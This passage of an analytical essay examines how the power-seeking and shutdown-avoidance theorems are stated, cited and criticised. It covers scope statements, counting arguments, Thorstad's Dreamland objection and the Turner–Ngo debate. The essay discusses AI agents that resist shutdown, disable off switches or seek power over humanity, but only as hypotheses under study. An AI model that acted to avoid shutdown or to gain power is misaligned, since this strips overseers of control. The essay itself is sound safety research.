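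Turner still agreed with the advice about citing the paper, but thought it no longer needed repeating. He had hedged more carefully than most other work he could recall did, and wrote that "at some point, you're hedging too much." He would add more hedges only if someone pointed out a specific and blatant oversight.

Turner could fairly argue that the paper had enough cautions, since by then they appeared in the introduction, the discussion and the conclusion. But the commenter had arguably found the kind of oversight Turner asked for. The listed limitations covered partial observability, optimal policies and finite environments, but omitted that the main claim holds only for environments with particular symmetries. Stating this condition would have helped readers more than another caution about superintelligence.

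### Notes added after publication

Some limits become clear to authors only when readers respond. In another discussion, a commenter argued that because designers control which rewards an agent trains on until it becomes highly intelligent, they might produce intelligent agents without large-scale ambition. Turner agreed and said he should have clarified that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies.

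Turner is much blunter in his later warning on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where he calls the post practically irrelevant to alignment. He expects it to harm readers' research intuitions unless they have already absorbed his argument that reward is not what trained agents optimize. If people read only one of his alignment posts, he wants it to be the one that makes that argument.

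The warning and the paper's footnote rest on the same objection, but they are likely to leave readers with different impressions. Readers of the footnote learn that an assumption holds roughly in some cases and fails in others. Readers who see only "practically irrelevant" in the warning could easily conclude that Turner had abandoned the concern about power-seeking, although the warning also refers them to his follow-up work on it with Tadepalli. The original text remains below the warning, including the claim that Omohundro's conjecture "bears out in toy models". Such a warning also reaches only people who visit the page, and by 2023 the results had been circulating for more than three years.

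### Which limits survive citation

Later descriptions of the theorem keep some of its limits and omit others. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to an AI system whatever its goal, is among the more careful. It quotes the condition about symmetries and notes that the theorem concerns most reward functions, not all. It also reports Turner's view that trained policies do not optimize reward, and leaves open whether frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. However, the same passage describes power-seeking as "not a hypothesis about future superintelligences" but something proven or measured, and lists the restricted settings in which that is true only afterward, so someone could quote the claim without its limits.

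In the abstract of their follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli write that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open and staying alive. They then add that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Unlike the 2021 abstract, this one puts the two best-known limits where nearly every reader will see them. But its summary of the theorem omits the symmetry condition, so it reads as if the theorem covered every fully observable environment, including the one-way street.

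Later work on trained agents shortens the result further, to the claim that most reward functions give reinforcement learning agents an incentive to take power-seeking actions. This version omits both the word "optimal" and the symmetries. The next sentence partly makes up for this by adding that a trained agent may not learn to optimize its training reward.

The summary on Longterm Wiki leaves out the most. It mentions optimal policies and symmetries but ends with the claim that the tendency follows from the structure of "many realistic environments". The abstract, reproduced on the same page, refers only to many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed. A three-by-three grid with a shutdown corner is one such environment. Six other pages on the wiki cite the entry, including one that makes the case for existential risk from AI.

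Four examples can't show how often citations drop limits in general. Three of them keep the word "most", but two omit the symmetry condition, which takes longest to explain. An author who wants citations to keep a limit should therefore make it short enough to fit in someone else's one-sentence summary.

An accurate reference to later work can still change how readers understand a theorem's limits. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner says the next chapter will "translate our theory from optimal policies to learned, real-world policies". A reader could conclude that the gap between optimal and learned policies has closed, although the theory still requires the training procedure to be retargetable.

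### Checklists and a pattern for the scope statement

Conferences now require some of this. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, introduced an author checklist in 2021. Authors report whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect their paper's contributions and scope, and whether they describe its limitations. For theoretical results, they also report whether they state all the assumptions and include complete proofs.

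An author could honestly answer yes to all of these questions and still end up in a dispute like the one over the power-seeking paper. The questions don't cover the title. They cover whether the set of assumptions is complete, but not whether it is stated in a form that a non-specialist could check against a particular environment, or what else would have to be true for the theorem to apply to a trained system.

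A scope statement can address the last two gaps by specifying the class the theorem covers, the class it doesn't cover and the missing step. For the shutdown result, it might read as follows.

1. *Covered.* "We consider finite, fully observable environments in which the long-run outcomes of avoiding shutdown include a relabeled copy of the outcome of accepting it. For an agent that maximizes average reward, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as accepting it under at least half the permutations of any reward function."
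2. *Not covered.* "The theorem does not apply to agents that fall short of optimal, to partially observable environments, or to environments where chance prevents the outcomes from matching. Behavior in those cases neither confirms nor contradicts it."
3. *Missing step.* "To conclude that a trained system would probably avoid shutdown, one must also assume that training produces a system that pursues some goal almost optimally, and that training is no more likely to produce goals that favor shutdown than our count implies. We do not establish either assumption."

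The introduction should describe what the theorem covers, next to the main claim, and the exclusions should come directly after the theorem. The missing step should go in the abstract, where people who cite the paper are most likely to find it. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "We prove this for optimal policies, and applying it to trained systems requires further assumptions about what training produces."

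## Presenting a theorem as a claim about tendencies

Authors like "tend to" because it covers most cases and a single counterexample doesn't refute it. But in everyday English, a tendency is a fact about how real things usually behave. If a make of car tends to break down, a buyer expects trouble from the next one because it comes off the same production line as the others. A theorem about reward functions doesn't describe a shared process that produces real systems, so it doesn't justify the same expectation about the next trained system.

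Turner and Tadepalli use "tend" in both senses. When they explain their title, they say they mean a tendency "across parameter settings", a count of how many settings of a decision procedure lead to a given result. In their conclusion, they write that their theory suggests sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that "tend to seek power over the world". Here the word describes future machines, but nothing in the sentence shows that its meaning has changed.

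Writers who rely on the informal argument can make the same mistake. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, titles a section "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals" but claims there only that such systems "might" develop instrumental objectives.

### From a count to a forecast

A forecast needs a named population, a way of counting its members, and a reason to think that training draws from that population with roughly the probabilities that the count implies. On the shutdown grid, nothing connects training to the possible ways of dealing out the nine numbers.

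Suppose training gives the robot one of these dealings as its goal, and each dealing that favors shutdown is w times as likely as each one that doesn't. There are eight dealings that don't favor shutdown for every one that does, so the robot enters the shutdown square with probability w/(w + 8). That is one-ninth if w is 1, one half if w is 8, and 90 percent if w is 72. Designers who want a working off switch are trying to make w large, and we can't infer from the theorem how well they will succeed.

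Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to look like "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs" about the reward function, and they count permutations partly to get around this. They add that their results hold even for an observer who knows exactly which reward function the agent will optimize. But an observer who knows that the highest number is on the shutdown square already knows that an optimal robot will go there. The fact that eight-ninths of the permutations would send it elsewhere doesn't help the observer predict what it will do.

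### Rearranging an agent's values

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds an objection on this gap. The example is an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can stay forever in either inner state on the right, but in only one of the two on the left. Thorstad assigns values to all eight states and then rearranges them:

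| | Shutdown | Start | Left entrance | Left inner states | Right entrance | Right inner states | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | Shut down |
| One rearrangement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 3 | Go right |
| Another | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | Go left |

If the agent is far-sighted, entering a room is strictly better under about 72 percent of all rearrangements of these numbers, shutting down is strictly better under about 19 percent, and the two tie under the rest.

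The agent with the actual values shuts down regardless of what the other rearrangements favor, so the 72 percent does not predict its behavior. Thorstad thinks the figure must therefore be meant as a claim about luck, that this agent could easily have ended up with one of the other rearrangements, most of which favor staying on. But the model contains no training process, so it gives no basis for saying which rearrangements the agent could easily have had.

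Thorstad compares the agent to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would describe a robber, but it would be odd to conclude that this person narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of permutations that favor a crime from one half to three-quarters, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous.

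The point about the individual agent is correct. The point about luck shows that the theorem lacks a premise about sampling, but not that the premise is false. The best reply is that people's values come from an upbringing and an evolved psychology that usually rule out a taste for robbery. Alignment researchers disagree about whether training ties an AI system's goals to human ones as firmly, and the comparison assumes that it does.

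Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This is good evidence that a model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what a model would do while pursuing a goal over many steps. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate matters, and the GPT-4o exchange is mostly evidence about understanding.

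### Replacing shutdown with Dreamland

Thorstad next argues that the same way of counting can give the opposite result. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and where it can move freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland.

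Splitting the grid's shutdown corner into eight had the same effect on a smaller scale. If the corner opens onto 72 connected squares instead, the highest number is in Dreamland 90 percent of the time. Adding these squares changes the result exactly as weighting shutdown 72 times more heavily did.

Thorstad offers the theorem's defenders two ways to respond. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then telling AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or they can insist that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same and value it accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second response, but points out that it abandons the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

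An author could keep a version of the count by counting outcomes that the agent's goals distinguish instead of states on the designers' map. Goals about the outside world would mostly not distinguish between the sheep-counting states, so Dreamland would count as roughly one outcome, as shutdown does. This repair is sensible, but it requires an assumption about the agent's goals, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need none.

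In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives an argument for survival that avoids the problem because it does not compare the sizes of separate regions. A surviving agent can normally do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would be if the agent had been destroyed, so survival includes the option that destruction offers and adds others. Splitting one state into many doesn't change this. Likewise, if an agent can also count sheep outside Dreamland, staying out keeps every option available. The argument fails if Dreamland offers something that exists nowhere else, or if the agent cares whether it was destroyed and not just about what happens afterward. Tarsney concedes that the argument takes "a modicum of idealization".

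Dreamland is a strong objection to forecasting from a count of states alone, but only a weak objection to the older idea that an agent loses options when it is switched off.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Even a perfect theorem about shutdown would fall far short of establishing existential risk. The argument for existential risk that Thorstad examines also needs the premise, called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This premise is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to them. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught.

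The theorem supports the claim that agents would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues go further, explicitly conjecturing that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in ...". Thorstad finds little argument for this conjecture. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales.

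This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorem to show that AI systems would try to take over. A defender can reply, and Thorstad agrees, that shutdown avoidance matters for a different part of the argument. People often answer worries about dangerous AI by saying that someone could switch it off, and a tendency to avoid shutdown would undermine that answer. An author can make this claim without mentioning disempowerment.

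Tarsney's discussion of conflict suggests how the remaining step might go. Power isn't always scarce. If friends are ordering pizza and each would defer to anyone who spoke up, all of them have complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's ability to get its way depends partly on others being unable to stop it. An AI system that wants to stay on when people want it off would have to take away at least their ability to turn it off. Disabling a switch is still far from disempowering humanity, and how far an agent would go depends on drawbacks and risks that the theorem's environments leave out.

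### Training that engineers can redirect

Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about how agents learn and what they train on. Turner and Tadepalli had already proposed one in 2022, replacing optimality with retargetability. Their definition concerns a decision procedure with a setting θ, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that each turn every setting favoring A into an allowed setting favoring B, and no two permutations ever produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings. Settings favoring B therefore outnumber those favoring A by at least n to one.

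One of their examples involves no goals, only a dial with six positions that controls Pac-Man. Position 1 sends him into the ghost, and the other five keep him alive. Turning the dial from 1 to any other position saves him, so the procedure is five-fold retargetable toward survival, and he survives at five-sixths of the positions. A "stubborn" procedure that sends him into the ghost at every position is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

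For a trained system, the dial is the reward function that engineers choose, and retargetability is a property of the training process. Applying the theorem to real systems then requires several assumptions:

- Changing the reward must change which long-run outcomes the trained system brings about. Redirecting its immediate actions is not enough, and Turner and Tadepalli consider that kind of retargetability less concerning.
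- This must work for enough reward functions to produce the required ratio, including ones whose outcomes are hard to reach.
- Engineers must choose among reward functions in a way that resembles the count.

Turner and Tadepalli support the first two by arguing that better training methods are useful because engineers can apply them to many tasks. They say that agents at the time were harmless because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on.

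This partly answers Thorstad's objection. It replaces a vague claim about values an agent could easily have had with one that researchers can test by changing the reward, retraining the agent and checking whether its behavior follows. But the third assumption is as hard to defend as before. An operator who wants Pac-Man to meet the ghost will set the dial to 1, however many other positions there are. If engineers can redirect training toward power-seeking, they can also redirect it away, provided they can tell which rewards lead to which behavior. To get a forecast from the theorem, an author has to argue that engineers often can't tell, which is a claim about the difficulty of alignment that the theorem doesn't establish.

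### Goals that fit the training rewards

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead take as their population the goals an agent could have learned, given how it behaved in training. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the coin game, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

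The agent then enters a new state, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One of its actions there leads to shutdown. Rewards in unvisited states had no effect on training, so rearranging them still gives a goal that fits the training data. The swapping argument from the power-seeking theorems then shows that if there are n states the agent could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

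To reach their result, Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that no training state is reachable from the new situation. They ask for research on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

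The condition on negative rewards has a large effect because in their setting the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas the robot on the grid collects the shutdown square's number forever. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in any of three other states, with a discount rate of 0.9 and independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1. Settling in a state yields ten times its reward in total, so shutdown is best only if its reward is at least ten times each of the others, which happens in one case in 4,000. If the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, every further step adds a negative reward, and shutdown is best in about 86 percent of cases. Engineers often do give an agent a small negative reward per step so that it finishes quickly.

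The uniform draw is the most doubtful assumption. In the coin game, the agent's habit of moving right carried over to new levels. If goals generally carry over like this, rewards in new situations depend on rewards in familiar ones, so freely rearranging the rewards in new situations poorly represents what training produces. Developers can also include shutdown in training, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting system. Still, this paper comes closest to a forecast, because it names a population that depends on training and states the sampling assumption clearly enough for critics to challenge it.

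### Tarsney's defense of power as a default goal

Tarsney makes less specific assumptions. Tarsney's random agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the values of outcomes never changes how probable a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. The results hold for every such distribution, so nobody has to defend a particular one.

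A random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. If the first option extends the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney takes this as partial support for the idea that survival, information and resources are default goals.

The main limit is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is happy with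 only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Predicting the choice requires knowing which sort of agent it is, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can avoid this problem in every case.

A simple calculation supports Tarsney's expectation that the results are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or resist it. Resistance fails with probability p, leaving the agent with an outcome worth 0. If it succeeds, the agent chooses among n outcomes. If the values of shutdown and the n outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent resists with probability (1 − p) × n/(n + 1). With three outcomes, the agent is more likely to resist than to accept shutdown only if the chance of failure is below one in three. With a vast number of outcomes, that threshold rises to nearly one half.

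Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it wants. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but says exact figures hardly matter when the stakes are this high, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

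### Gallow's narrower findings

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random desires but reaches a much weaker conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Every possible world has the same expected value for her, high and low values are equally likely, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes another. The description of a world includes what Sia did to bring it about. Surviving and doing nothing is therefore a different outcome from being destroyed, so Tarsney's argument from inclusion doesn't apply. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is staying alive.

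Gallow finds three biases. Sia somewhat favors acts that leave less to chance, because the value of an act with many possible results is an average, which is less often the highest. She also favors choices that allow more choices later. In many simple decisions, she is more likely to keep her current desires than to change them, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

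That last bias resembles the power-seeking theorems, but it can get Sia killed. Gallow describes a game in which she can take a safe option and stop, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she can play up to nine rounds, she has ten plans for when to stop, and nine of them begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the ten, she has only about an even chance of surviving. The biases can also conflict, since plans with many later choices often leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow admitted to having "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a case a reader had raised.

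Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but almost nobody chooses either. Similarly, a proof that one action is more likely than another does not show that an agent will probably take it.

The weakest part of Gallow's model is the assumption that desires are independent. An agent that loves a world full of paperclips will probably love the same world with one more paperclip in it, but the model treats those two desires as unrelated. Gallow answers critics of the distribution over desires by asking which one they would use instead. Anyone who writes "most goals" in an abstract should be able to answer the same question.

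### A weak and a strong wording

For the shutdown grid, a weak wording of the tendency claim would be:

> "For any nine different rewards, eight-ninths of the ways to assign them to the grid make every far-sighted optimal policy avoid shutdown. This is a count of reward functions, and we make no claim about which of them training would produce."

A strong wording would be:

> "A robot trained on this grid will probably avoid shutdown. We assume that training gives it a goal defined over these nine squares, and that it pursues this goal optimally and with foresight. We also assume that training is less than eight times as likely to produce any given goal that favors shutdown as any given goal that does not."

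Training robots and watching where they go could refute the strong wording, while only a mistake in the mathematics could refute the weak one. Defending the strong wording requires an estimate of how heavily training favors goals that accept shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar in effect assume that, among goals that fit the training data, training doesn't favor those that accept shutdown at all. None of these authors has measured whether it does.

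## Presenting a theorem as an intuition pump

An author can also offer a theorem purely as an aid to thinking, without forecasting anything. The term for such an aid, "intuition pump", comes from *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett's (1980) reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett replied that Searle had built a device that provokes intuitions through variations on a thought experiment.

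Dennett thought Searle's intuition pump misled people, but he did not object to the method. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a blog post on his writings, quotes him describing intuition pumps in 1980 as tools for persuading and teaching, and in 2013 as tools for thinking. In *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (Brockman, 1996), he admits that his first use of the term was derogatory, and says of intuition pumps, "They're not arguments, they're stories." If an author calls a theorem an intuition pump, some readers will probably take it as an admission of weakness.

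### Turning the knobs

Dennett took his main test from Douglas Hofstadter, his co-author on *The Mind's I*. The reader varies each detail of the story, or "turns all the knobs", to see whether the intuition stays the same. For Searle's Chinese room, the knobs included the system's size, speed and material. Dennett and Hofstadter advised mistrusting a thought experiment "if the oversimplifications are the source of the intuitions" rather than just a way to hide irrelevant detail.

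Dennett demonstrates the test on a thought experiment by Greene and Cohen, in which evil scientists design a man called Mr. Puppet to lead a life of crime. Readers are supposed to conclude that he isn't responsible for his crimes. Dennett replaces the scientists with an indifferent environment, turns a killing in a drug deal into a banker's murder of someone about to expose his embezzlement, and renames the man Captain Autonomy. None of these changes should affect the verdict, yet it now seems much less obvious. Dennett concludes only that the details were producing much of the intuition, not that Captain Autonomy is responsible.

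With a theorem, an author can turn the knobs by calculation. On the three-by-three shutdown grid, some changes make no difference and others reverse the result:

| Change to the grid | Share of dealings in which the robot stays out of shutdown |
|---|---|
| None: the robot settles on the highest number | 8/9 |
| It checks three squares at random and settles on the best of them | 8/9 on average |
| It settles on the lowest number | 8/9 |
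| The shutdown corner becomes eight corners with a number each | 1/2 |
| It always goes up and right | All or none, depending on where the shutdown corner is |
| It wanders at random forever | None |

The second row follows because the robot checks the shutdown corner a third of the time, and the corner is then the best of the three a third of the time. In the last row, a robot that keeps wandering will eventually step into the one square it can't leave.

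The theorem is about optimal policies, but the result on this grid hardly depends on optimality. It depends on the robot being able to pick a square, reach it and stay there, and on neither its way of picking nor the count of dealings singling out the shutdown corner. To judge whether the result bears on a trained system, a reader should therefore ask about those features first. *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) argues that intuition pumps rooted in science can contribute to discovery as well as persuasion. The table is a small example, since it points toward Turner and Tadepalli's concept of retargetability.

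### Turner and Ngo on spherical cows

Turner defended the early power-seeking theorems in a similar way during an online discussion with Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent develops. He expected that, if trained on a random reward function, a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably acquire such goals, but a randomly initialized neural network would probably get stuck early and never learn to represent goals.

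Turner accepted this. Ngo then went further and argued that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". For example, the optimal policy for human reproductive fitness would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and people with it would probably be born knowing vast amounts. Describing that policy doesn't help predict what people actually do.

Turner gave three reasons for disagreeing:

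- Engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. He conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover only simple algorithms that store a separate value for each state, which nobody uses for serious work.
- If a safety proposal fails at the optimum, anyone who expects it to work along realistic training paths needs a strong explanation.
- Optimal behavior is easier to theorize about than nearly optimal behavior, so it is the natural place to start.

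Ngo replied that approximately none of the non-trivial convergence results hold for the methods engineers use, and that one can understand imperfect agents without understanding perfect ones. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, was not going to take over the world. As a test case, he proposed an emulated human in a simulation of the ancestral environment, and asked whether it is safe, how one could make it safer, and what happens if one keeps selecting for intelligence. He expected Turner's kind of theory to be actively harmful for answering these questions.

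Turner compared the dispute to the physicists' joke about modeling a cow as a sphere. In his analogy, he was explaining how spherical cows roll downhill, and Ngo was objecting that real cows aren't spheres. He argued that it was better to start with the sphere and then work out which differences from real cows matter. He called power-seeking by optimal agents a "relaxed problem", whose solution people could use to update their intuitions where appropriate.

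Ngo answered that some simplified models, such as behaviorism, leave the people who study them understanding less than before. His main objection was that optimal policies are a different phenomenon from the one Turner wanted to understand. An optimal policy stored as a table is a "cheat sheet" listing the right action for every situation, and it resembles skill only in very simple cases. Ngo compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. In Ngo's version of the joke, Turner could model the cow as a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, so what looked like a prediction that the cow would roll downhill was really a prediction that the hill would fall into a black hole.

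Turner agreed that alignment researchers should be more critical of their abstractions, then tried to show that this one was useful. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, the theory could rule out some behavior by a superintelligent agent without predicting exactly what it would do.

Turner also proposed a way to tell good uses of the theory from bad ones. Suppose the laws of physics let an agent become a god by performing some convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would do so immediately, but a real agent might never find the series, so the result for optimal agents doesn't predict what a real agent would do. Shutdown is different, because people can already see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, and a superintelligent agent could see this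 too.

Ngo raised two more objections before leaving the discussion. The first was that instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues the goals it has learned, not how it increases reward during training. The second was that the goals agents learn may be distributed very differently from reward functions. For example, training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. Turner called the second point important, but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealized theory made people reason worse.

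Turner later reversed this judgment in a note added to the thread. He wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that not listening to him was a serious error that made Turner's own work "way less impactful". He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for a system that has its own internal goals and compares plans using its own concepts, but not for optimal policies under a reward function.

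### What the modest framing protected

Calling the theory a relaxed problem fairly answered the complaint that real agents aren't optimal. It didn't answer Ngo's objection that optimal policies are the wrong phenomenon to study, because an aid to thinking is only useful if it directs attention to the right thing. Admitting that an assumption is a simplification isn't an adequate defense if the assumption changes the phenomenon being studied.

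Turner also drew broad conclusions despite this framing. In the same discussion, he predicted that policies from a capable but imperfect learning algorithm "will tend to resist shutdown". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he drew on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to argue that maximizing an objective is a poor frame for alignment. This is a normal use of an intuition pump, and it shows how a bad one can do harm, since a researcher may choose years of work based on a simplified case without claiming that it describes a real system.

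The exchange weakened the informal argument less than it weakened the formalism. Ngo did not conclude from the flaws of optimal policies that AI systems would be safe. But he already took AI risk seriously, so his response is weak evidence of how skeptics would respond to the same framing.

### Schelling's segregated line

Economists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what we can learn from simplified models. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), one of their standard examples, centers on rules that readers can try out with coins rather than on a theorem.

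In the simplest version, 70 people, 35 of each of two kinds, stand in a line in random order. Each person is content if at least half of their eight nearest neighbors are of their own kind, and 26 people start out discontented. The discontented people take turns moving to the nearest place that satisfies them. After two rounds everyone is content, but the line now consists of six blocks averaging about 12 people, and about four-fifths of the average person's neighbors are of their own kind. Thirty people have no neighbors of the other kind, though nobody required this.

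Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about but not necessarily how it did. Schelling showed that mild preferences can be enough to produce sharp segregation, so one can't infer from a city's segregation that its residents wanted it. Russell's coffee-fetching machine is a how-possibly explanation of an agent disabling its off switch.

Explaining how segregation actually arose takes historical evidence. Schelling left out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that the process he modeled might rank third in importance. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as practiced in America. This is compatible with the claim that the model shows how segregation could possibly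 arise.

### Credible worlds

Few authors want to claim only that something could happen. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines a later presentation of the checkerboard version of the model, where Schelling cautiously concludes that certain mechanisms "could work". Sugden thinks it would be disingenuous to read this as a claim about the model alone, because Schelling spends so long on real situations, such as where black and white players sit in a baseball camp's cafeteria. The same applies to a theorem paper that opens by discussing the incentives of intelligent agents and later describes its result as only a simplified case.

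In Sugden's account, readers apply a model to the world by induction, much as someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia expects it in Cleveland. Robustness can strengthen that inference. A result is robust if it persists when the modeler changes the unrealistic assumptions. Schelling listed five elements of the line that are easy to vary, including the size of a neighborhood and the rules for moving. When he cut the neighborhood to three people on either side, the same starting line still ended up sorted, in ten smaller blocks averaging seven people.

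Sugden points out that checks like this never leave "the world of models", so the second support is credibility. The model should describe a world that could exist given what we know about causes, as a realistic novel describes people who could exist. Its assumptions must fit together and fit the evidence, but they don't have to match any actual place. The philosopher Uskali Mäki disagrees about what such models are, and thinks Schelling isolated one causal connection by neutralizing others, such as zoning and differences in income. On either view, the mechanism in the model must be able to operate in the world.

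The power-seeking theorems are robust to some changes but not others. Their conclusion held when Turner and his co-authors replaced independent random rewards with permutations, and optimal agents with retargetable ones. It weakened slightly when Pac-Man's ghost moved at random, and it reversed when Thorstad replaced shutdown with Dreamland. The versions in which it held all assume a way of counting goals that doesn't favor shutdown, so their agreement can't support that assumption.

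Ngo's criticism resembles Sugden's credibility test. Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would need infinite computing power, so no training process could produce one. A system that plans imperfectly toward goals it has learned is much more credible. Turner's narrower use of the theorems brings them closer to such systems, but requires a new bridging assumption that training produces such systems.

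### Whether an aid to thinking risks anything

The main drawback of calling a theorem an intuition pump is that a claim offered only as an aid to thinking may seem impossible to get wrong, and readers have no reason to give credit to a claim that can't be wrong. Sugden is impatient with economists who admit in private that their models are just a game, and asks why he should spend time listening to them if they don't intend the models seriously.

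Calling a theorem an intuition pump can also let it escape scrutiny. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer on how this happens. A modeler, Q, proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Other people shorten this to "Q shows that X" and treat X as plausible in the real world. When a skeptic questions the assumptions, these people answer that all models are unrealistic, or that X should be taken seriously until tests reject it. A theorem about shutdown could escape scrutiny in the same way if its supporters cite it as proof but call it an intuition pump when someone objects.

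*Chameleon models in economics* (Hatcher and Minford, 2023) argues, in reply to Pfleiderer, that economists should test chameleon models against data rather than reject them in advance for being unrealistic. Researchers can't test an alignment theorem this way without a bridging assumption.

A better defense is that intuition pumps can fail, and that authors can specify how. John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that scientific thought experiments can always be reconstructed as arguments from explicit or unstated assumptions. If he is right, calling something a story doesn't exempt it from criticism. A theorem is easier to criticize than most stories because its author has already written the assumptions down. For the shutdown grid, an author could expose the intuition pump to failure like this:

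> "We offer this theorem as a simplified case. Its conclusion still holds when the agent chooses badly, but it weakens or reverses when we divide shutdown into many states. The theorem is a poor guide to systems that do not choose among long-run outcomes, and we would stop using it if training turned out to produce only such systems."

The first two sentences commit the author to calculations that a reader can repeat. Correct calculations may earn some trust from machine learning researchers, but they aren't evidence about trained systems. Only the last sentence describes a finding about training that would count against using the theorem. Without it, the author is again making a claim that no experiment could weaken.

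## Pairing a theorem with a trained model that shows the behavior

Calling a theorem an intuition pump leaves open whether training ever produces the behavior the theorem describes. An author can look for evidence by pairing the theorem with a model organism, a model built to show the failure. For the shutdown theorem, that could be a network trained to avoid the shutdown square. How much evidence the network provides depends on how strongly the researchers had to steer training toward the behavior, and on whether the network avoids the square for the reason given in the theorem.

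### Four levels of realism

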